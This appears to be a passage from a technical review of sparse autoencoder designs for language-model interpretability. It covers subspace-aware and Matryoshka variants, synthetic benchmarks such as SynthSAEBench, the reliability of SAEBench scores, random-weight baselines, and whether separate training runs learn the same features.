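| 4 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 17.9 | 15.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 25.9 | 22.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 31.8 | 646.8 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

In most cases, TopK used about two latents per dimension, as we would expect if each axis needs one latent for each sign. At an L0 of 64, an average of 16 active latents were available for each feature, just enough for the largest ones. At an L0 of 32, only eight were available, and a 16-dimensional feature then involved about 647 latents, or 16% of the dictionary. Some of these latents probably also served other features. Despite using so many latents, TopK explained only 47% of the feature's variance, down from 93%, while the groups explained 83% at the same L0.

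Dalili and Mahdavi trained 4,096 groups of six latents on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, with 20 groups active per input. They compared these groups with ordinary designs that had the same number of decoder directions and an L0 of 120. They tested absorption for first letters and for ten families of concepts, including weekdays, countries and colours.

| | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | Subspace-aware |
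|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| First-letter absorption | 21.7% | 25.3% | 37.5% | 11.3% |
| Concept-family absorption | 52.7% | 55.2% | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Automated interpretation | 86.3% | 87.7% | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The concept-family comparison favours the subspace-aware design, because it counts a group of six latents as one unit for this design but only one latent for the others. In another test, every design could use up to six decoder directions per family, and a classifier had to identify the member, such as which weekday a text mentioned. Its accuracy was 86.2% with the subspace-aware design and 68.9% with BatchTopK, the best of the others. The subspace-aware design's advantage in first-letter absorption depended on the settings, and TopK had less absorption with 49,152 decoder directions at L0s of 60 and 120.

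In Mistral-7B, a larger language model, a single group represented the months as a ring in calendar order. In prompts that called for a month name, removing this group's dimensions from the activation vector reduced the probability of a month name from 86% to 41%. Removing a weekday group's dimensions reduced it only to 85%.

The main drawback of the subspace-aware design is worse reconstruction. On GPT-2 small, it left 1.3% of the loss unrecovered, about three times as much as TopK. Groups are also harder to describe, and finding a group does not reveal what its individual dimensions mean. A group can contain more than one concept. For example, one group in GPT-2 small responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in a different region of its six dimensions. The nuclear norm only partly limits wasted dimensions. In another synthetic test, it reduced the number of dimensions that groups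 used for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, though one would have been enough.

### Reweighting, tying and distillation

Cui and colleagues keep the usual architecture but weight the reconstruction error. Their analysis of feature recovery, covered earlier, suggests giving less weight to dimensions of the activation vector that mix many features. The weighted error is

$$\sum_i \gamma_i^2\,(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2 \qquad \text{with} \qquad \gamma_i = s_i^{\alpha}$$

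Nobody can directly measure how many features a dimension mixes, so the method uses the dimension's variance, $s_i$, as a proxy and assumes that higher variance means less mixing. With $\alpha = 1$, an error in a dimension with twice the variance counts four times as much. On Pythia-160M, with TopK and $k = 32$, this setting raised the automated interpretation score by an average of 3.8 percentage points, with gains from 0.8 to 6.9 points across the 12 layers. The method adds almost no computation, but it may reconstruct low-variance dimensions poorly. It is also unclear whether variance is a good guide in the residual stream, where single dimensions need not have any meaning. The interpretation score does not measure whether the decoder directions became less mixed.

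Tying the encoder and decoder weights, so that both use the same directions ($W_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}$), should discourage absorption, which depends on a difference between the two. In a ReLU autoencoder, a parent latent whose encoder and decoder both pointed along the parent feature would still fire when the child was present. If the child latent also included the parent feature, the reconstruction would then include the parent twice. TopK offers less protection, because the parent latent's activation can still fall outside the k largest. Tying does not help with hedging, which changes both directions in the same way, and it prevents the encoder from compensating for overlap between features. Chanin and colleagues and Cui and colleagues use tied weights to simplify their mathematics, so their results do not show how much tying improves a language model's dictionary.

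Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, address another problem, which is that separate training runs often produce different latents. After training a Matryoshka autoencoder, they score each latent in its smallest level by how much it affects the language model's prediction. For one token, the score is

$$\lvert a_i\,(\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{d}_i) \rvert$$

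where $a_i$ is the latent's activation and $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the activation vector. They rank latents by the 99th percentile of this score over many tokens and keep the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total. These latents form a core. The next training run keeps the core's encoder directions fixed and learns everything else again.

On Gemma-2-2B, 197 latents were in the core after both the sixth and seventh runs. Dictionaries of about 65,000 latents built around them had better absorption and RAVEL scores than standard Matryoshka dictionaries, but much lower interpretation scores at the lowest L0s. The core latents did not count towards the limit on active latents in the main comparison, which gave the new design an advantage, but a version that counted them showed similar trends. Finding the core took seven runs of 500 million tokens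 each, although later dictionaries can reuse it without repeating those runs. The core comes from the narrowest level, where hedging is likely to be worst, so fixing its encoder directions could also preserve any mixed features in them.

### Which problem each design exchanges for another

The table compares the rebalanced and distilled versions with a standard Matryoshka autoencoder, and every other design with an ordinary autoencoder. Entries marked with an asterisk follow from how the design works and still need testing on language models.

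| Design | What it reduces | What it can make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Absorption and splitting, at least on Gemma-2-2B | Hedging in the inner levels*, reconstruction |
| Rebalanced Matryoshka | Hedging* | Absorption |
| Matching pursuit | Encoding errors | SAEBench scores, speed |
| Subspace-aware | Splitting of features with several dimensions, absorption at some settings | Reconstruction, ease of description |
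| Reweighted | Latents that are hard to describe | Reconstruction of low-variance dimensions* |
| Tied | Absorption* | Encoding errors* |
| Distilled Matryoshka | Absorption, differences between runs | Descriptions at low L0, training cost |

Hedging is the hardest of these problems to fix by design, because all seven designs still minimise the squared error that causes it. Rebalancing reduces only the extra hedging that the inner levels cause, so someone who needs clean directions for general concepts may still need a wider dictionary and have to accept more absorption. For detecting a broad concept, where gaps in a latent's coverage matter most, the evidence on Gemma-2-2B is strongest for Matryoshka. A subspace-aware dictionary suits concepts such as months or colours better, if the user can tolerate a less accurate reconstruction.

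## Can today's designs recover features that are known in advance?

The comparisons on language models in the previous section rely on indirect scores. In February 2026, two research groups tested current designs on large synthetic data sets whose features they had chosen. In both tests, most designs missed or distorted many features, even though the data were only sums of feature directions. The two groups disagree about which design does best.

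### How SynthSAEBench builds its data

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed SynthSAEBench to combine difficulties that earlier synthetic tests had mostly studied one at a time. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The program generates each activation vector in five steps:

1. Draw a number $g_i$ from a normal distribution for every feature. The numbers for different features are slightly correlated.
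2. Mark feature $i$ as present if $g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the feature's intended frequency and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a cut-off. For a feature meant to appear on 2.5% of inputs, the cut-off is 1.96.
3. Remove every child feature whose parent is absent. If several children of one parent remain, keep one at random.
4. Give each remaining feature a strength, typically between 4 and 5, and scale each child's strength by its parent's.
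5. Add up the feature directions, multiplied by their strengths, and a fixed offset.

The hierarchy consists of 128 trees with 85 features each. A root such as "animal" has four children, such as "dog", and each child has four children of its own, such as "golden retriever". The tree continues for one more level. Siblings are mutually exclusive, as an animal cannot be both a dog and a bird. The other 5,504 features belong to no tree. Intended frequencies range from 0.05% to 40% of inputs, and an average input contains 34 features.

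### Good features and good reconstruction in different designs

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs on these data: L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit. Each had 4,096 latents. They trained each design five times at each L0, with L0s from 15 to 45 and 200 million samples per run.

Matryoshka had the best latents by both F1 and MCC, with a peak F1 of about 0.88, but it reconstructed the activation vectors poorly. Matching pursuit reconstructed them well but had poor latents. JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed similarly on every measure.

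For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a supervised probe for each of the 4,096 most common features, and the probes reached a mean F1 of 0.974. Each probe takes a dot product with the activation vector and applies a threshold, as a JumpReLU encoder does for each latent. An encoder with an F1 of about 0.97 therefore exists for these features, but training without labels did not produce it.

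Matching pursuit's good reconstruction seems to come from accidental overlap between features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the autoencoders' L0 at 25. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap. As overlap grew, the other designs explained less variance, while matching pursuit explained more, even though its MCC and F1 fell.

A calculation with random directions shows how this can happen. The table gives how much matching pursuit would explain with a dictionary of 4,096 random directions if all 25 selections did as well as the first.

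| Dimensions | Cosine similarity of the closest direction | Squared length removed per step | Explained after 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.22 | 4.9% | 72% |
| 768 | 0.13 | 1.7% | 34% |
| 1,536 | 0.09 | 0.8% | 19% |

Later selections would do somewhat worse in practice, but the trend is the same as in the experiment. In a crowded space, a flexible encoder can reconstruct much of a vector from directions unrelated to the vector's features.

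The ranking was mostly stable when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations, the frequencies or the depth of the hierarchy. The main exception was when they made each feature's strength vary widely. Every design then had a higher MCC and a lower F1, and the old L1 design had the highest MCC. Their explanation is that very strong firings make a feature's direction stand out, while very weak ones are hard to tell from overlap. They don't know why L1 did so well.

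Matryoshka's results also depend on how training handles dead latents. At an L0 of 15, many of its latents almost stopped firing. The usual auxiliary loss trains dead latents on the error of the whole dictionary. This is the wrong target for a latent in an inner level, where the error is much larger. A separate auxiliary loss for each level reduced the problem but did not remove it.

### Why the best L0 can be lower than the true L0

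The true L0 of 34 includes all 16,384 features, but a dictionary of 4,096 latents can have a separate latent for only a quarter of them. Chanin assumes that these are roughly the 4,096 most common. If each of the other 12,288 features appears on at least 0.05% of inputs, an average input contains at least six of them, so at most about 28 of its 34 features would have a latent.

An autoencoder with an L0 of 34 would have to activate some latents whose features are absent, which lowers precision. This fits the results for Matryoshka, whose F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30.

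Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same pattern in their earlier test with 25 latents and 50 features, where the best L0 was about 7.6 instead of 11. The right L0 for a language model should also depend on the dictionary's width, so a value that suits a dictionary of 32,768 latents may be too low for one with a million.

### A test with the right width and the right L0

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the dictionaries had an L0 of 20, the true value, and one latent for each of the 3,200 features, so a shortage of latents cannot explain the failures. The features had random directions in 100 dimensions and occurred independently. In one version of the data, every feature appeared on 0.625% of inputs. In the other, frequencies ranged from about 6% down to one input in 300,000.

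| Design | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, uneven frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 features) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

The count of three for BatchTopK includes every feature whose cosine similarity with some latent was above 0.8. The three unsuccessful designs still explained about 67% of the variance when the frequencies were equal, and all four designs explained about 71% when they were uneven.

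These figures are largely consistent because, when feature frequencies were uneven, the autoencoders recovered almost only the most common features. The most common 7% to 9% account for 50% to 59% of all feature occurrences, so a dictionary can represent more than half of the occurrences while missing over 90% of the features. This explains much of the reconstruction score, but it doesn't help someone looking for a rare concept, such as a particular kind of deception.

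By the same calculation, the most common 43% of features account for almost 99% of occurrences. If TopK recovered roughly these, the features missing from its dictionary account for only about 1% of occurrences, so most of its remaining error must have come from choosing the wrong latents or giving them the wrong activations.

It is unclear why TopK succeeds. *Sanity Checks* attributes its success to the strict limit on every input, which leaves training less room to find other solutions. But the limit does not match the data particularly well, since the number of features present typically varies between about 15 and 25. TopK and BatchTopK also did equally well in the much less crowded test by Tang and colleagues, so the large gap between them in the more crowded test may depend on heavy overlap, training settings, or both.

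### Two rankings on the same benchmark

*Sanity Checks* also ran its four designs on SynthSAEBench. Its recovery score is the highest cosine similarity between each feature and any latent, averaged over the features.

| Design | Explained variance, $k = 20$ | Recovery, $k = 20$ | Explained variance, $k = 100$ | Recovery, $k = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
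| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

Matryoshka came last here, although it had the best features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's comparison. TopK, which they had not tested, came first.

The two comparisons probably used very different widths. A dictionary of 4,096 latents that matched 4,096 features perfectly would score only about 0.35 on recovery, because the other 12,288 features would resemble their closest latent only by chance. TopK's score of 0.83 therefore implies that it had many more latents. The MCC in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's comparison does not penalise a narrow dictionary for missing features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had also adjusted the JumpReLU settings and Matryoshka's auxiliary loss to suit these data.

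Neither table is enough to conclude that one design is best at finding features. A fair comparison would train TopK and Matryoshka at the same widths, with settings chosen equally carefully, and report both scores. *Sanity Checks* also found that TopK's lead did not carry over to a language model, where versions with partly random weights scored close to the fully trained one.

### Why small tests look so much better

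In the small tests from *Sparse but Wrong*, BatchTopK recovered every feature at the true L0. The table compares the larger of those tests with the newer data.

| | *Sparse but Wrong* | SynthSAEBench | *Sanity Checks*, equal | *Sanity Checks*, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 50 | 16,384 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Dimensions | 100 | 768 | 100 | 100 |
| Features per dimension | 0.5 | 21 | 32 | 32 |
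| Overlap with the closest feature | 0 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Frequency of the most common feature relative to the rarest | 7 times | 800 times | Same | 20,000 times |
| Latents per feature | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Relations between features | Correlation | Correlation and hierarchy | None | None |

The overlap of 0.36 comes from a formula that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give for random directions. If $N$ features have random directions in $D$ dimensions, the closest neighbour of a given feature overlaps with it by at most $x$ with probability

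$$\left[F_D(x^2)\right]^{N-1}$$

where $F_D$ is the cumulative distribution of the squared cosine similarity between two random directions. Overlap falls quickly as dimensions are added but rises only slowly with the number of features.

Overlap alone seems enough to make BatchTopK fail under these training settings. BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200 features in the equal-frequency data, even though the data have no correlations, hierarchy or rare features and the autoencoder had enough latents.

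One reason is interference, which can make a one-step encoder choose the wrong latents even with a perfect dictionary. By the same idealised calculation as in the section on encoding, roughly 29 of the 34 largest pre-activations in SynthSAEBench would belong to features that are present. In the 100-dimensional data, only about seven of the 20 largest would, so training has to learn the directions from mostly wrong codes. Features at right angles don't interfere with each other, so they avoid this problem.

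Uneven feature frequencies cut TopK's recovery from 99.9% to 43%, because rare features contribute little to the loss and appear in few training examples. But they helped the other three designs, which recovered hardly anything when all features were equally common. A few hundred frequent features are apparently easier to learn than 3,200 features that each contribute the same small amount to the loss.

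It is uncertain which data set is closest to a language model. Small tests with features at right angles are clearly too easy, because they leave out superposition. The *Sanity Checks* data are probably too crowded. Their features overlap by 0.36 with their closest neighbours, and random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would overlap that much only if there were more than $10^{60}$ of them. SynthSAEBench has about the overlap that a billion features would have in that model, which is more plausible but still a guess. Real features may also overlap more than random ones if related concepts have similar directions.

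### Is the training method at fault?

Every feature in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's data is a straight direction, yet no sparse autoencoder design recovers the features perfectly. They conclude that the bottleneck lies in the designs and their training, not in the linear representation hypothesis. They therefore reject the idea that sparse autoencoders do badly on language models only because the models' concepts are not straight directions.

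There is good evidence that they are right about detecting features in their own data. The supervised probes show that the information is available to a simple encoder, and later work has closed the gap without labels. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, repeatedly proposed a change to the Matryoshka design, trained the result on SynthSAEBench and wrote a report. With occasional human suggestions, it raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84 within about two days, while keeping the dictionary at 4,096 latents.

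One of its changes gives the encoder a chance to correct itself. After choosing latents in the usual way, the encoder computes the remaining error $\mathbf{r}$, adjusts its pre-activations $\mathbf{p}$, and chooses again:

$$\mathbf{p}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{p} + 0.3\,W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{r}$$

Suppose the feature directions for "dog" and "wolf" have a dot product of 0.5, the direction for "past tense" is orthogonal to both, and the encoder uses these same directions. An input contains "dog" at strength 1 and "past tense" at strength 0.4, and at most two latents can fire.

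| | Dog | Wolf | Past tense | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pre-activations | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Dog and wolf |
| After the correction | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.52 | Dog and past tense |

A single correction worked best. With more than three, the autoencoder explained more variance but tracked the features less well, much like matching pursuit. The other changes included starting with a high $k$ and lowering it during training, consistent with the earlier finding that a high L0 is easier to undo than a low one.

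A commenter on the post reported an F1 of 0.989 from another method, which removes each active latent that contributes too little to the reconstruction. This is higher than the supervised probes' 0.974, so the probes' score is not an upper limit. The method can use the other active latents to account for overlap, whereas a probe detects each feature separately.

The directions are harder to fix. To estimate the highest possible MCC, the post's author gave a decoder with 4,096 latents the true feature activations, so that the encoder could make no mistakes. After training, the MCC was still only about 0.87. The likely cause is hedging. For example, suppose a parent feature has four children without latents, each present on a fifth of the parent's inputs and equally strong. The decoder direction that minimises squared error is then

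$$\mathbf{f}_{\text{parent}} + 0.2\,(\mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2 + \mathbf{f}_3 + \mathbf{f}_4)$$

If the features are at right angles, its cosine similarity to the parent is only 0.93, however good the encoder is. Removing this error would take more latents or a different loss.

None of these gains has yet carried over convincingly to language models. The search used the same synthetic data for development and scoring, so some of the improvement may be specific to that data. On language models, the correction step seemed to break the autoencoder at a weight of 0.3, and at lower weights its effect was hard to distinguish from noise in the benchmark scores.

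*Sanity Checks* offers some evidence that the training method is at fault. TopK found nearly all the features in the equal-frequency data, so the data contained enough information to identify them. The other designs failed with the same width and average L0. Poor settings could still be part of the reason, since the same training choices may suit TopK better than the other designs.

The argument is weaker for real language models. Synthetic data made of straight directions cannot test whether a model's features are straight, and the circular representations of days and months are evidence that some are not. Both explanations could be true. A better autoencoder might recover all the straight features and still split each curved one among many latents.

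## Do the quality scores tell good features from bad ones?

Researchers often rank designs by the indirect scores in SAEBench. In May 2026, Chanin tested six of those scores: sparse probing, sae-probes, automated interpretation, RAVEL, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP). A useful score should barely change when someone repeats the test on the same dictionary, agree with the features' true quality where that is known, and separate better dictionaries from worse ones.

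### Repeating a test on one dictionary

Chanin ran each test five times on a public Gemma-2-2B dictionary of about 65,000 latents, with a new random seed each time. The dictionary stayed the same, so any spread in the scores came from the test.

| Measure | Mean score | Standard deviation | Relative noise | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
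| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.3% | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

The last column shows how far apart the scores of two dictionaries must be, with one run of each, for the difference to be significant at the 95% level. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single run. Because the standard deviation is estimated from only five runs, the multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96. The threshold is therefore $2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 3.93$ single-run standard deviations.

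For TPP with 50 latents removed, the threshold is almost as large as the score itself. For automated interpretation, the threshold is much smaller relative to the score. Cui and colleagues' average gain from their reweighted loss is above its threshold, but their smallest gain on any layer is below it. These thresholds are rough guides for other dictionaries, and they don't account for differences between training runs of the same design.

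RAVEL's mean score is reliable, but the cause and isolation scores it averages are not. Each of those had a standard deviation of almost 0.02 across runs, while the mean's was only 0.001, so the two must have moved in opposite directions.

### Agreement with known features

For the second test, Chanin trained 35 dictionaries on the synthetic data from SynthSAEBench, using five designs at seven values of L0. Each dictionary had room for only a quarter of the features. Chanin then built synthetic versions of three of the measures. The 92 probing tasks tested for the presence of a single feature or a combination such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098". TPP used 60 groups of four sibling features, and SCR used about ten pairs of features from different trees. Automated interpretation and RAVEL need real text, so this test could not cover them.

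The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the MCC. A value of 1 means the score ranks the dictionaries in the same order as the MCC, and −1 means the reverse order. All the features in these tasks were common enough that a dictionary should have had a latent for each.

| Measure | Fewest latents | Medium | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
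| Sparse probing, combinations (1, 4, 16) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing agreed fairly well with the MCC. It can identify a poor dictionary but can hardly rank the better ones, because their scores are close to the maximum. With 16 latents, almost every dictionary recognised single features with an accuracy above 0.99, although the MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

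SCR agreed with the MCC only when the test removed few latents. Even then, 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries scored higher than the perfect dictionary Chanin included, which had the true directions and activations. This is likely because a perfect dictionary uses one latent for each feature, so removing ten latents takes out the unwanted feature and nine others, some of which the classifier may need. In a dictionary that spreads the unwanted feature over ten latents, all ten removals help. This would also explain why better dictionaries scored worse when the test removed 500 latents.

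SCR's agreement with the MCC was also fragile. On three variants of the synthetic data, the correlation at ten latents ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, though each variant had only five trained dictionaries. Raising the biased classifier's training batch size from 16 to 64 lowered the correlation on the original data from 0.79 to 0.54.

As a control, Chanin ran the tests on rare features that should have no latent of their own, where scores should correlate only weakly with a dictionary's quality. Sparse probing passed this control on the original data, but TPP scores had a correlation with quality of 0.42 using ten latents and 0.75 using 100, higher than on features that did have latents. Chanin suspects that TPP partly measures mixing between the two groups of features. If so, the leakage that hedging causes contributes to the TPP score.

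### Scores during training

In the third test, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens, with $k$ at 50 or 100, and scored them repeatedly during training. Reconstruction, probing, interpretation and RAVEL scores improved with training. TPP fell for all four dictionaries when it removed 50 or more latents, but rose for all four when it removed ten or fewer. SCR fell for both BatchTopK dictionaries even with ten latents removed, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

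Chanin assumes that training improves a dictionary, and so treats a score that falls during training as clearly faulty. But the training loss also rewards splitting and absorption, so a concept could spread over more latents as training continues. In that case, SCR and TPP might fall because the dictionary is getting worse. The synthetic results are stronger evidence against the two scores than their fall during training, because the true features were known in the synthetic data.

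Chanin measured how well each score separates dictionaries by dividing the spread between the four dictionaries by the fluctuations within each training run. When this ratio is near 1, the score from a single checkpoint is weak evidence of which dictionary is better. The ratio was 14 for reconstruction error, 5 to 7 for sae-probes, 2.6 for RAVEL and 1.8 for automated interpretation.

These four dictionaries were deliberately very different. Most published comparisons involve smaller changes, so Chanin also trained four versions of Matryoshka that differed only in how many nested levels each training step used, with three runs per version. Only seven of 34 scores clearly differed between versions: four basic scores (including reconstruction error), sae-probes with one latent and with five, and RAVEL. The scores' rankings also barely agreed, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, compared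 with 0.44 for the very different dictionaries.

Flaws in the scores may not fully explain the second result. If the four versions learned almost equally good features, even a perfect score could not rank them reliably from a few runs. Still, the result means that a small lead on one of the noisier scores is poor evidence that a new design is better. Reconstruction error separated the dictionaries best, but it can't replace the other scores. When L0 is below its true value, reconstruction error is lower for a dictionary of mixed features than for the correct one.

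Chanin recommends against using SCR and TPP, and considers sae-probes, which has many more tasks, the most reliable of the six. The audit did not cover the absorption measure.

### Dictionaries with random parts

A repeatable score can still be easy to get without learning any features. To measure the score an untrained dictionary gets, Chanin gave a dictionary random weights and set its threshold so that as many latents fired as in a public Gemma Scope dictionary.

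| Measure | Public dictionary | Random dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.291 |

The random dictionary gets a probing score of 0.74, above the 0.5 that guessing would give, because each of its 16,000 latents responds to some direction in activation space, and a few will happen to line up with any given concept. Its interpretation score is close to the 0.71 that a scorer can get by always answering "no".

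*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* sets a harder test, with three baselines that are only partly random:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, while the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or higher. The encoder learns freely.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

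The experiments used 500 million tokens and dictionaries of about 74,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In the paper's headline comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing with RAVEL. These baseline scores come from more than one baseline, as the BatchTopK scores at an L0 of 160 show.

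| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| RAVEL | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

No single baseline comes close on every measure. The probing result comes from the frozen decoder, whose RAVEL score is only slightly above the 0.5 that an edit with no effect would get. The editing result comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which falls well behind on probing with five latents. The 0.03 gap in one-latent probing is also within the noise that Chanin measured for that test, so a more precise test might have separated the two dictionaries. The five-latent test is more precise, and the best baseline's gap there is 0.05.

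Similar RAVEL scores on other layers are even less informative. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, fully trained dictionaries scored only 0.51 to 0.53, and the baselines matched them because no dictionary could edit these attributes well.

Probing and interpretation scores depend only on the encoder, as Chanin's shuffled decoder showed, and two of the three baselines have a fully trained encoder. Their good scores may therefore reflect encoders that learned when each latent should fire. The baseline with the frozen encoder is the fairer comparison for these two measures, and it did worse. It lost 0.08 and 0.12 on the two probing tests, and only about 30% of its latents had an interpretation score above 0.7.

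### How much can a soft-frozen decoder learn?

A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. *Sanity Checks* argues that this is too little to reach a real feature. In 2,304 dimensions, the chance that a given feature lies within 37 degrees of any of the 74,000 starting directions is below $10^{-315}$.

The calculation is correct for an exact match, but a latent can learn a large part of a feature without matching it. If the starting direction $\mathbf{s}$ is at right angles to the feature $\mathbf{f}$, the latent can turn to

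$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{s} + 0.6\,\mathbf{f}$$

The latent's cosine similarity with the feature is then 0.6, while two random directions in this space have an average similarity of about 0.017. The latent would be a poor estimate of the feature's direction, but much better than a random direction.

*Sanity Checks* also reports results with tighter limits. The next table compares them with results from a frozen decoder whose starting directions came from the same distribution.

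| Largest turn allowed | Largest learned component | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 18° | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 26° | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 37° | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Letting decoder directions rotate up to 18 degrees from their random starting points raised the RAVEL score by 0.12, about three quarters of the difference between a frozen decoder and a fully trained one. Editing therefore depends on learned directions, but they only need to be roughly learned. This is a serious weakness in a test of disentanglement, because most of a soft-frozen latent's direction can be random without lowering the score.

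*Sanity Checks* presents its results as a criticism of the scores, not a judgment of sparse autoencoders. It recommends training the three baselines alongside every new design and reporting the gap between the design and the baselines on each measure. A large gap would be better evidence of learning than a high score alone.

### Do separate training runs find the same features?

Another way to test a dictionary is to train it again from a different random start. Two random starting directions are almost at right angles, so if both runs end with nearly the same direction, that direction must come from the data.

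In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched the latents of the two autoencoders one-to-one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

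Separate runs shared 42% of their latents on a layer of Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents per dictionary, but only 30% on Llama 3 8B, with 131,072. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.87. A single run therefore probably misses many concepts that another would find.

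Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept that training runs differ but argue that researchers should measure consistency and try to improve it. Their score, the pairwise MCC, compares a trained dictionary with a second trained dictionary, instead of with the true features as the MCC does.

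A TopK dictionary of 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M scored about 0.80. This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because an average similarity includes partial matches, while their count requires two close matches. Song and colleagues also used half as many latents and chose the settings that gave the most consistent features for each design. Common features were much more consistent than rare ones, with average similarity rising from 0.51 for latents that fired at most about twice per million tokens to 0.96 for the most active ones.

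They also had a language model rate the similarity of paired latents' descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those below 0.11 averaged 1.7, so latents with similar directions usually represented similar concepts.

### Why some latents do not reappear

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Zeroing a group of stable latents damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than zeroing four times as many unstable ones. More training reduced instability only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

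The unstable latents were not simply noise, because together they occupied nearly the same region of activation space in every run. That region had fewer effective dimensions than the stable latents' region. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the pattern with 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions, giving 80 of them random directions and placing the other 20 in a single plane. Almost every run recovered the 80, but a latent for one of the 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. When many features share a plane, many sets of directions can reconstruct it, so different runs can learn different sets. The same could happen with a curved feature such as the months of the year, though this experiment does not prove that all unstable latents arise this way.

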